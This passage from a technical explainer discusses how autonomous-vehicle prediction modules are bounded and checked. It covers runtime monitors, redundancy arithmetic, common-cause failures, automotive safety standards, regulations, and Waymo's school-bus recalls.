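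A well-measured uncertainty can still lead to worse driving. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen et al., 2024) compared five designs, all using the learned forecaster Trajectron++, on 12,452 cases from nuScenes. Two measures of uncertainty came from the forecaster's output: how spread out the most likely path is, and how evenly the probability is divided among the paths. When uncertainty was high, one planner kept further away from the nearest road user, while another concentrated on staying in its lane.

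| Uncertainty measure | Planner's response | Overall cost | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Spread of the likeliest path | Keeps away | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Spread of the likeliest path | Keeps to its lane | −0.49 | 7.77 |
| Division among paths | Keeps away | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Division among paths | Keeps to its lane | −0.19 | 8.28 |

The costs are in hundredths, relative to a system that knows the other road user's true future, and lower is better. The overall cost includes progress and lane-keeping, while the safety cost depends only on the smallest distance to anyone else. When both planners used the spread as their uncertainty measure, the planner that kept away did better than the baseline on both costs, but the lane-keeping planner's safety cost was 17 times the baseline's. If the distances are in metres, these differences average only a few centimetres,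 but they show that the choice of uncertainty measure depends on the planner.

The same study derives a requirement on the module from a limit on the whole system. In its simplest form,

P(bad plan) = P(bad plan | good forecast) P(good forecast) + P(bad plan | poor forecast) P(poor forecast).

Suppose at most 2 percent of plans can be bad, and the planner produces bad plans 1 percent of the time after a good forecast and 20 percent of the time after a poor one. The module can then make poor forecasts in up to 5.3 percent of cases and stay within that limit. If a different planner produces bad plans only 5 percent of the time after a poor forecast, and still 1 percent after a good one, the module can make poor forecasts in up to 25 percent of cases.

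### A simple check on a complex planner

Adding a monitor is another way to tolerate poor forecasts. In the safety layer that Pek and colleagues tested on recorded Munich traffic, a complex planner proposes a path, a simpler monitor checks it, and a verified emergency manoeuvre takes over if the check fails.

In this arrangement, the planner doesn't need its own safety guarantee, though it would be useless if it constantly proposed unacceptable paths. The monitor has to reject almost every dangerous plan, including those that look safe because perception or prediction was wrong. The fallback has to be safe from wherever the car is when the monitor triggers it, and it can't rely on the component that just failed. The mechanism that switches from the planner to the fallback also has to work reliably and quickly enough.

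A planner can adjust a rejected plan instead of making an emergency stop. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the planner gradually shifts the intended acceleration towards that of the fail-safe manoeuvre until the path passes the check. A passenger might not notice many of these corrections. The planner uses the full fail-safe manoeuvre, which braked at 4 m/s² in the evaluation, only if nothing milder passes.

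The monitor's own perception is harder to keep simple. If the monitor uses the main perception system's object list, it misses every pedestrian that system misses. If it has its own perception, that software may be almost as complex as the software it checks. Engineers can reduce the problem by having the monitor detect only whether something is in the way, not what it is. They can also require the main system to submit evidence with each plan, such as laser measurements showing a clear lane, so the monitor only has to check that evidence. *Certified Control* argues that the classic runtime monitor is insufficient for self-driving cars. It tests an alternative architecture on laser-based obstacle detection and camera-based lane following, in simulation and on a small physical racecar.

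### Primary, guardian and fallback

Two-out-of-three voting is a common way to combine three systems, and it works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake. But Mobileye points out that there is no majority if one system outputs a left turn, another a right turn and the third straight ahead. Mobileye's alternative has a primary system that gives an answer (for example, where the lane is), a guardian that checks whether the answer is valid, and a fallback that gives its own answer. The car uses the primary's answer if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's otherwise.

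Mobileye states in an investor presentation that if each system fails with a probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability on the order of ε². This is easy to check. The combination fails if the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer, which has a probability of ε². It also fails if the fallback is wrong when the car needs it, either because the guardian correctly rejected a wrong answer or because it wrongly rejected a right one. Each of these has a probability of ε²(1 − ε), so the total is

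ε² + 2ε²(1 − ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³,

exactly the failure probability of a two-out-of-three vote. If each system fails once in 1,000 critical situations, the combination fails about three times in a million. To reach one failure in a billion, each would have to fail no more than about once in 55,000.

The primary-guardian-fallback design also limits false alarms. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, a car that brakes whenever any one of three sensors triggers braking will brake unnecessarily three times as often as a car relying on one sensor. If a guardian wrongly rejects the primary's answer, the fallback may supply another acceptable path.

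The theorem assumes independence, so the design has to provide it. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* describes two separate channels, one with only cameras and one with radar and laser sensors, each of which has to detect everything relevant to driving. In the more common approach, sensor fusion, all the sensors contribute to a single model of the surroundings. Mobileye sells the two-channel design and so has an interest in the comparison, but its objection to fusion is reasonable, because if the fused model has the wrong speed for a bus, every component that uses the model gets the same wrong speed.

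### What ISO 26262 gives credit for

ISO 26262 allows developers to divide a safety requirement between two components, a process called ASIL decomposition. They may split a D-rated requirement into two B-rated ones, into C and A, or into D and QM (quality management, meaning ordinary development without special safety procedures). Each component must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent.

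For a learned planner with a monitor, the natural split is QM for the planner and D for the monitor, because the procedures required for D don't fit a neural network. Everything the monitor relies on must then also meet D, including its sensors, its perception and the fallback. The extra work this requires may explain why *A Fail-safe Architecture for Automated Driving* presents its safety design for path planning as able to comply with ISO 26262 without too much redundancy. A second copy of the same network doesn't justify a lower grade, because both copies contain any mistake the network learned in training.

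The rule divides up development procedures and provides no failure rates, so the ratings of two B-rated components can't be combined into a known probability of failure. It covers only malfunctions, not a working network that mispredicts a towed pickup. A company still needs a numerical budget to find out whether a monitor makes the module's errors rare enough to tolerate.

### The budget with a monitor

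Without a monitor, a module that handles ten critical situations an hour is allowed to fail in at most one in a billion of them. If an independent monitor misses one in 1,000 module failures, the two fail together in p × 0.001 of situations, where p is the module's failure rate. The module can then fail in up to one in a million situations.

Now suppose that a share c of the module's failures also defeats the monitor, for example because both use the same blinded camera, and that the monitor misses a share m of the rest. The limit becomes

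p × [c + (1 − c)m] ≤ 10⁻⁹.

With c at 1 percent and m at 0.001, the bracket is 0.011 and p can be at most about 9 × 10⁻⁸. The shared failures therefore reduce the module's allowance to about an eleventh of what it was. A better monitor barely helps, because even if m were zero, p could only rise to 10⁻⁷.

For a speed of 25 mph, the table shows the allowance for other values of c and how much failure-free driving would demonstrate each one at 95 percent confidence.

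| Module failures that also defeat the monitor | Module may fail once in | Miles without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million situations | 7.5 million |
| 0.1% | 2 million situations | 15 million |
| 1% | 11 million situations | 82 million |
| 10% | 101 million situations | 760 million |

Without a monitor, the distance would be 7.5 billion miles. The first three distances are within the 270 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported by September 2026. A large company could therefore test its module against such a limit by running it on old recordings, if it has kept them and can recognize a dangerous forecast that led to no crash.

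Crashes caused by the fallback also count against the budget. If the monitor raises a false alarm in one critical situation in 1,000, and the resulting manoeuvre causes a serious crash once in every 10,000 uses, false alarms cause 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per critical situation. This is a hundred times the whole budget, even if the prediction module never fails.

### Failures that defeat both

The value of c is much harder to establish than the module's failure rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of module failures also defeat the monitor, engineers need to observe 299 module failures, and the monitor must catch them all. A module that fails once in a million critical situations would take about 30 million hours, or almost 750 million miles, of driving to produce that many failures. Engineers can speed this up by feeding wrong forecasts into the planner and checking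 whether the monitor detects them. But this only tests the monitor when its own inputs are fine, so it measures m, not c.

Failures with a shared cause, which safety engineers call common-cause failures, are easy to overlook. Low sun can blind every camera on the car at once. If a map lacks a new cycle lane, it can cause errors in both the planner and a monitor that uses the map to determine where cyclists can go. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both fail on a pickup towed backwards, because the recordings contain hardly any examples. Even different kinds of sensors can share a blind spot. The rear section of the bus in San Francisco, for example, would have blocked a laser beam as well as a camera's view of the front.

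*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives the classic evidence from ordinary software. It tested 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than if their failures had been independent.

Learned models seem to have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) found that image classifiers with different architectures made errors on the same images much more often than chance would explain. The overlap between networks and people was only slightly greater than chance. Although the study was about photographs, it suggests that a monitor using geometry and braking distances would be more independent of a learned planner than a second network would.

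Components that share an input can get worse together, as the aircraft example in Deglurkar and colleagues' study illustrates. They tested several ways of tracking vehicles on a runway, all using detections from the same neural network, and made the camera images brighter or darker. The design with no uncertainty estimate and one of the more sophisticated designs often got worse in similar ways. The researchers suspect that no tracker could do much once the network's detections were wrong.

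None of these studies gives a value of c for a prediction module and its monitor. A company that assumes 1 percent needs evidence from its own system. Assuming zero means relying on independence between the module and its monitor, which earlier experiments give good reason to doubt.

### When there is no forecast to bound

An end-to-end stack uses one learned model to turn sensor data into a planned path, possibly without a separate forecast. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described a single network that goes from camera images to control commands. Waymo's learned decoder still produces forecasts alongside the car's candidate paths. But a path from such a model doesn't have to follow from its forecasts in a way engineers can check, so bounding the forecasts doesn't make the path safe.

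The monitor therefore has to check the planned path instead. In January 2026, Nvidia described such an arrangement for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, in which an end-to-end model drives and a conventional safety stack runs in parallel. This kind of monitor can treat the entire driving model as a black box, but it still needs a way to predict where other people will go.

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving this job to a vision-language model, a general-purpose network that answers questions about images. The model receives a front-camera image with the planned path drawn on it and judges whether the path is safe. Without calibration, one model flagged 4.6 percent of the paths that led to collisions in simulation, and another flagged 39.1 percent.

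The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state and used conformal prediction to set its alarm threshold. They calibrated dangerous paths separately from the far more numerous safe ones. With a permitted miss rate of 10 percent, the two monitors flagged 89.6 and 88.4 percent of the dangerous paths, close to the 90 percent target, but also 51.8 and 44.5 percent of the safe ones. With a combined threshold, they flagged only 15.4 and 11.9 percent of the safe paths, but they also caught fewer of the dangerous ones, 70.9 and 66.7 percent.

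About one path in six in this test was dangerous because the researchers chose scenes with hard braking, people in the road and walls. Dangerous paths are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so false alarms would outnumber correct ones by more than in the test. If one path in 10,000 were dangerous and the first monitor kept the same error rates, about one alarm in 5,800 would be correct. At ten checks a second, the monitor would raise about five false alarms every second. That rate would probably be lower on quiet roads, but it would have to be many orders of magnitude lower for the monitor to be usable.

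A permitted miss rate of 10 percent also does little to relax the driving model's failure budget. Even with no shared failures, the driving model could produce a dangerous path no more than once in 100 million critical situations. A miss rate of one in 1,000 would require at least 999 dangerous calibration cases, but the final calibration step here used 856, many of them frames from the same simulated drives.

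### A monitor made from a prediction module

*Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors as Forward Reachable Set Estimators* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks a planned path against forecasts of where other road users might go. This makes the black-box prediction module part of the monitor, so its errors need a bound here too.

Their monitor turns the module's output, a set of possible paths with probabilities p_i, into a region made of one ellipse around each forecast position. It chooses the ellipse sizes c_i that minimize the total area

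a₁c₁ + … + a_M c_M

while making sure that

p₁(1 − e^(−c₁/2)) + … + p_M(1 − e^(−c_M/2)) ≥ τ.

Here a_i depends on how spread out path i is, and τ is the total probability that the ellipses must contain. A computer can solve this in microseconds. Conformal prediction then scales all the ellipses by a common factor so that they contain the true position often enough in the calibration data.

Minimizing the area can remove a rare but dangerous outcome. Suppose the module gives a probability of 0.98 to a bus continuing and 0.02 to it stopping, with the same spread around both positions. If τ is 0.95, the smallest region is a single ellipse around the moving bus. Scaling can't restore the ellipse around the stopped bus, because its size is zero. If τ is 0.99, the region also includes an ellipse around the stopped bus, so τ needs to be very close to 1 for the monitor to catch the kind of misplaced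 confidence seen in the recalls.

The published guarantee also mistakenly subtracts the allowance for a limited calibration set from the permitted miss rate, δ, instead of adding it. With 1,000 calibration cases, a δ of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the correct upper limit on the miss rate is 8.9 percent, but the printed formula gives 1.1 percent.

The monitor also guards against forecasts that stop matching reality. It compares two hypotheses, that the module is reliable and that its errors are larger than usual, each starting at a probability of 50 percent. Suppose the typical spread is 1 metre under the first and 3 metres under the second. If a bus turns up 3 metres from its forecast position, the observation is about six times as likely under the second hypothesis, and the probability that the module is reliable drops to 14 percent. The monitor enlarges the ellipses accordingly, and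 switches to a worst-case reachable set if that probability falls below a set threshold.

This might have helped in San Francisco, where the rear of the bus was visibly slowing. But the monitor can't react until it detects an error, and a bus braking at 3 m/s² is only 1.5 metres behind a constant-speed forecast after one second.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the monitor on nuScenes, with a module trained in Singapore. They report that it balanced false alarms and missed dangers better than the other methods they compared. Since the dataset contains only safe driving, they created dangerous plans by changing the car's timing so that it would meet another vehicle where their paths crossed. The other vehicle still drove as it had in the recording, so the test shows whether the monitor detects a bad plan in ordinary traffic, but not whether it works when another driver behaves unusually.

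### Certifying the chosen path

Engineers can also calibrate the predicted clearance between the car and other road users. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, do this for a planner that selects one of 15 candidate paths for the next four seconds. They use the planner's forecasts to predict the smallest clearance along the chosen path, then subtract the clearance the path would have had in the recorded traffic to find the overestimate. The usual conformal ranking of these overestimates gives a correction in metres. If the predicted clearance is 2 metres and the correction is 1.43 metres, the method certifies a clearance of at least 0.57 metres.

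The calibration includes the planner's choice of path, because a planner that picks the path with the best predicted clearance tends to pick one whose clearance the forecasts overestimate. The study used 300 driving sessions from nuPlan, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing. Each session contributed one decision, so related moments from the same drive didn't count as separate cases.

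The researchers compared a prediction based on a single forecast with a more cautious one, which averages the clearance over the worst 10 percent of sampled futures:

| Basis of prediction | δ | Correction | Paths with a certificate of zero or more | Coverage | Falsely certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 0.1 | 1.43 m | 68.7% | 93.3% | 0.7% |
| Worst 10% of futures | 0.1 | 0.03 m | 87.3% | 96.7% | 2.0% |
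| Single forecast | 0.05 | 3.66 m | 40.7% | 96.7% | 0.7% |
| Worst 10% of futures | 0.05 | 0.24 m | 84.0% | 97.3% | 1.3% |

Coverage is the share of test sessions in which the actual clearance was at least the certified clearance. The cautious prediction needed almost no correction at a δ of 0.1 because it already allowed for bad outcomes, so the planner could certify many more paths. But the number of falsely certified paths, which would have overlapped with another road user, rose from one to three out of 150. Three cases are too few to show a real increase, and they are also compatible with a true rate of about 5 percent.

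At a δ of 0.1, the guarantee allows a false certificate in up to one session in ten. That rate is 100 million times the budget of one in a billion. With one decision for each of ten critical situations an hour, it would mean one false certificate an hour. Many would cause no crash, because the car replans long before the four seconds are over. With 150 calibration sessions, the correction is finite only down to a δ of about 0.7 percent, so a smaller δ would need more data.

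The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the monitor misses a dangerous path. If only 2 percent of the chosen paths were dangerous, a monitor that certified every path would satisfy a δ of 0.1 and catch none of them. Marques and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on dangerous paths alone, but a company then has to collect or simulate enough of them.

The recorded road users couldn't react to the chosen path either. The study's planner also builds its candidate paths along the lane by fixed rules rather than with an end-to-end model. Chang and Ahmed tried a related check in 50 simulated scenarios where the car could act on the result, but they left out the calibrated correction, so the guarantee didn't apply. The check kept the planner's original choice in 93.2 percent of 5,409 decisions. It raised the average minimum clearance from 1.223 to 1.238 metres, a difference that could be due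 to chance, and didn't change the overall collision score.

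## What evidence do safety standards and regulators ask for?

None of the four main safety standards for self-driving cars prescribes a value of δ, a maximum region size or any other output bound for a prediction module. A company must set its own limits, such as a δ of 0.1 or 0.001 for calibrating its prediction regions. It must also justify those limits and provide evidence that the car meets them. Regulators mostly take the same approach, and in the United States the federal regulator usually examines the evidence only after something has gone wrong.

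### What each standard adds

Under ISO 26262, engineers list how a malfunction could injure someone, grade each hazard, and derive requirements for the parts involved. For a bus pulling out, this would cover a memory fault that corrupts the bus's measured speed. The standard sets no numerical limit on wrong forecasts, even for a prediction module with the strictest rating, D, because its failure-rate limits apply only to hardware.

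ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers software that works as built but not well enough to be safe. Engineers following it look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as an articulated bus whose rear section hides its front. They try to make the known dangerous scenarios safer and search for unknown ones. The company must define how much remaining risk is acceptable and how much testing would support a claim to have met that limit, but the standard doesn't set either number.

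ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI components. It adds requirements on training data, testing and operation, including what to do after retraining. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A fixed output bound would be such a requirement. Companies must instead build a safety argument for each project.

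UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases, which are structured arguments that the whole car is acceptably safe. Phil Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists many hazards and weaknesses that a safety case should address, and it requires independent assessment, but it doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full International Standard, and ISO already lists it as due for revision. One proposed successor, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (ISO, 2026), would have been another such specification, but ISO abandoned it on March 16, 2026. ISO now plans a series of full standards. It received the proposal for the first part on March 3 (ISO, 2026) and has since registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (ISO, 2026), on definitions, and *Road Vehicles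 — AI Safety — Part 2* (ISO, 2026), on general requirements. Registration comes before the committee draft, so companies can't yet comply with either.

Part 2 is meant to apply to every AI technology and application, so it is unlikely to include a bound for motion forecasts, though later parts on machine learning might. According to the German standards body DIN, work on two related technical reports began on June 2, 2026. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) is more relevant to output bounds than DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), which is about examples. Technical reports offer guidance but don't impose requirements.

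### From a missed stop sign to a test score

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, works through the specification for a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. One hazard is driving through a stop sign. A safety analysis of the whole vehicle determines how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs in that distance gives the permitted probability of missing each one. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but if the car met 500 stop signs and could miss one, the limit would be 0.2 percent per sign.

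The network gets many images of each sign as the car approaches, so engineers must decide how many detections the car needs. They use the car's speed and worst-case braking to work out how far away it needs them. Hawkins concludes that the network must detect a stop sign in 95 percent of frames when the sign is within 80 metres and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. It must also rarely report a sign that isn't there, because needless braking could cause a rear-end collision.

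Two very different detectors could meet the 95 percent requirement. At 15 m/s, the car covers the 80 metres in just over five seconds, or 53 frames at ten frames a second. A detector that misses two or three scattered frames on every approach meets the requirement and would almost never miss a sign completely. Another detector might find 19 of every 20 signs in every frame but never find the twentieth because a branch partly covers it. It also meets the requirement, but it would completely miss 25 of the 500 signs. The requirement therefore also needs a limit per sign.

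The requirement on false detections is ambiguous, so two engineers could test different things and both claim to have checked it. Where there is no sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the network must report nothing in more than 99 percent of such frames, or that it must not report a false sign with more than 99 percent confidence.

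Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one that developers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score depends on how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how closely its boxes fit the signs. Fit is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width has a fit of 0.8/1.2, or 0.67.

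The combined score doesn't measure distance in metres, so engineers still have to show that a network scoring 0.90 places signs within 1.2 metres. They also have to show that better boxes can't make up for missed signs. Hawkins acknowledges the need to justify the threshold but doesn't do the calculation.

The network must also reach this score across different levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. The listed levels allow 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires samples of every viable one. With 43 classes of sign, there would be 74,304 cases if all were viable, more than the roughly 52,000 images in the dataset. Hawkins fills gaps with artificial fog, rain and glare, so the evidence partly depends on how realistic these are. The photographs come from Germany, although the car is meant for Britain. Hawkins removes signs that Britain doesn't use, but this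 doesn't add any British signs that are missing.

People who did not develop the network then assemble a separate set of images to verify it, with extra examples of extreme conditions. The chosen network keeps its score above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If the car could meet thicker fog, the developers have to report this weakness to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who might restrict the car to driving in lighter fog. An earlier processing step can also reject an image that is too dark or noisy, and the car can then enter a safe state.

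The example ends without giving a figure for the residual risk or returning to the permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. A network with a score of 0.90 might meet that limit or miss many times more signs than it allows. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves risk analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, so they would still have to determine whether the network meets the limit.

### The same steps for a prediction module

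A requirement on a prediction module can avoid some of these problems by counting encounters instead of frames and keeping errors in metres. Suppose the hazard is hitting a vehicle that slows down or stops ahead. With invented numbers, the requirement might look like this:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Conditions | City streets with limits up to 40 mph, no snow or dense fog, and perception errors of at most 0.5 metres |
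| Region | An area for each vehicle ahead at every tenth of a second for the next three seconds |
| Coverage | The vehicle stays inside all its regions in at least 99.9% of encounters of each type, with 95% confidence |
| Calibration data | At least 2,995 independent encounters of each type, recorded with the current perception software and planner |
| Monitor | An alarm if a vehicle leaves its region or one of the conditions fails |
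| Response | Switch to the reachable set and increase the gap; stop relying on the bound across the fleet after more than 20 misses in 10,000 encounters |

At the permitted miss rate, 10,000 encounters would produce about ten misses. More than 20 would occur in only about one in 600 samples of that size, so a fleet that meets the permitted rate would rarely lose its bound.

A large fleet could probably record 2,995 buses pulling out within a fairly short time, but it may never encounter 2,995 pickups towed backwards. For types this rare, the car would have to use a reachable set from the start, which requires recognizing that the vehicle is one of these types. If the car treats the pickup as an ordinary vehicle, it will use a region calibrated on ordinary vehicles.

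For a car with ten encounters an hour to stay within 10⁻⁸ serious crashes an hour, no more than one miss in a million can lead to a serious crash. Evidence that so few misses lead to crashes has to come from the planner, monitor and fallback.

### Where the bound enters a safety case

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets", and supports it with narrower ones until each rests on evidence. The bound would help to support the claim that wrong forecasts rarely cause collisions. That claim depends on five others:

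1. The hazard analysis has identified the situations in which a wrong forecast is dangerous.
2. The regions have the stated coverage when the conditions hold.
3. The conditions hold while the car is driving, or the monitor detects that they don't.
4. The planner avoids the regions, or a safe fallback takes over.
5. The remaining failures are rare enough for the limit on the whole car.

Calibration directly supports only the second claim. The third needs evidence about weather, perception and traffic, and the fourth needs tests of the planner and fallback together.

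For the fifth, engineers can combine tests with recordings from the road. If they sort encounters into types, Dong and colleagues' formula for a component's failure probability becomes

λ = q₁λ₁ + … + q_nλ_n,

where q_i is the share of encounters of type i and λ_i is the failure rate in them. Tests can supply the failure rates, because engineers can stage as many buses pulling out as they need. Recordings from the road supply the shares.

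Suppose the module fails in 0.02 percent of encounters with vehicles following a lane, 0.2 percent of those with turning vehicles and 2 percent of those with buses pulling out. If these types make up 95, 4.9 and 0.1 percent of encounters, respectively, the module fails about 3.1 times per 10,000 encounters. If a new bus depot raises the share of buses to 1 percent and the share of turning vehicles stays the same, the rate rises to about 4.9. Engineers can calculate this increase without repeating any tests. The calculation leaves out any type of encounter that nobody thought to include, so it depends on the first claim.

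Recordings can also disprove a claim. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when part of the safety case no longer holds. The miss rate, with its limit of 20 in 10,000 encounters, could be one such indicator. ISO/PAS 8800 also includes periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument while the cars are in use.

### Should the targets be numbers?

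Numerical targets let outsiders check a company's claims. If a detector must find signs in 95 percent of frames, a reader can work out that it might never find one sign in 20. A requirement to detect signs "reliably" would not reveal this. With a numerical target, the company must also state what it is counting, over what distance and under what conditions.

The objection to using failure rates for design faults is that a rate suggests chance, while a design fault causes a failure every time its trigger occurs, and any new release can introduce one. People may also treat a precise number as more certain than the assumptions behind it. A calculated risk of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour appears to meet a limit of 10⁻⁸, but the comparison is meaningless if the engineers guessed how often the monitor and module fail together.

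ISO's specification has a clause on the role of both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, so its committee evidently expects companies to use both. The objection to quantitative targets is convincing for very low rates that nobody can measure directly, but much weaker for a target such as 99.9 percent coverage, which a few thousand encounters can test. A company can use such a target for a learned component without treating its faults as random, as long as it repeats the test for each release and still investigates every serious miss.

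### What the law requires

Where the law does set numbers, they apply to the whole car. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has applied since 2021 and includes a rule about slower vehicles that cut in. If the difference in speed is v m/s, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact as the other vehicle enters the lane exceeds

v/12 + 0.35 seconds.

The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the car must avoid the collision if it has more than 1.18 seconds before impact. It can do so by predicting the manoeuvre or by braking quickly once the manoeuvre begins, so the regulation limits the outcome and lets the manufacturer decide how to design the prediction module. The UN has also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which relies more on safety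 cases, audits of safety management and monitoring of cars in use.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles before they go on sale. As adopted in August 2022, it requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the residual risk. A note gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though the manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. At 25 mph, this figure is a little over a third of the 2019 American road death rate. Demonstrating that rate by road testing alone would take about 750 million miles without a death.

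The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorization, but it describes the required level of safety in words. The government has to write safety principles that aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". These drivers crash less often than the average driver, so the standard is stricter than one based on the usual crash statistics. A company can compare its cars with them only after someone has estimated their crash rate.

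In the United States, NHTSA does not approve new vehicles or technologies in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Those standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and none limits how often a prediction module may be wrong. States can impose their own conditions. California, for example, requires a company to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles before deploying driverless cars.

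### The school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On October 17, 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after the media reported that one of its cars had driven around such a bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably occurred before.

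Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on.

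The filing therefore links the original fault to prediction, though it doesn't mention a learned model and leaves the cause field blank. A bound on the bus's position would probably not have helped, because the bus was standing still and the car could drive past without entering any area the bus might soon occupy. The software needed a separate rule to stay stopped while the bus had its stop arm out, whatever it predicted the bus would do. After Waymo's update, the car no longer prioritized getting out of the way.

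Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars were passing school buses and found the flaw. The update reached all affected cars between November 5 and 17. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The measured rate revealed a systematic fault that no earlier rate could have predicted.

The explanation may not cover every incident. Atlanta's schools counted six incidents from May to November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. In Austin, one car reportedly drove on while a student was still crossing the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend operations there during pick-up and drop-off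 hours.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT that the update had made Waymo's cars better than human drivers around school buses. The recall filing gives no rates for Waymo's cars or human drivers that would allow a comparison. CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* that Waymo received a 20th citation in Austin after it said it had fixed the problem.

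An incident on January 12, 2026, had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car with no passengers stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The Waymo car had already stopped and drove on because of the worker's answer, so a better forecast might have made no difference. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

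In autumn 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether Waymo's remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the agency counted happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. One aim of the query is to identify what caused the incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The public record attributes the original fault partly to a change in prediction, but does not attribute the later incidents to that change.

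Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. It also said it would answer the agency's questions and supported further discussion of how recalls should work for software that can be updated, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. The absence of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, Waymo would need 2,995 independent encounters without a violation. Its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could probably collect that many during a school term.
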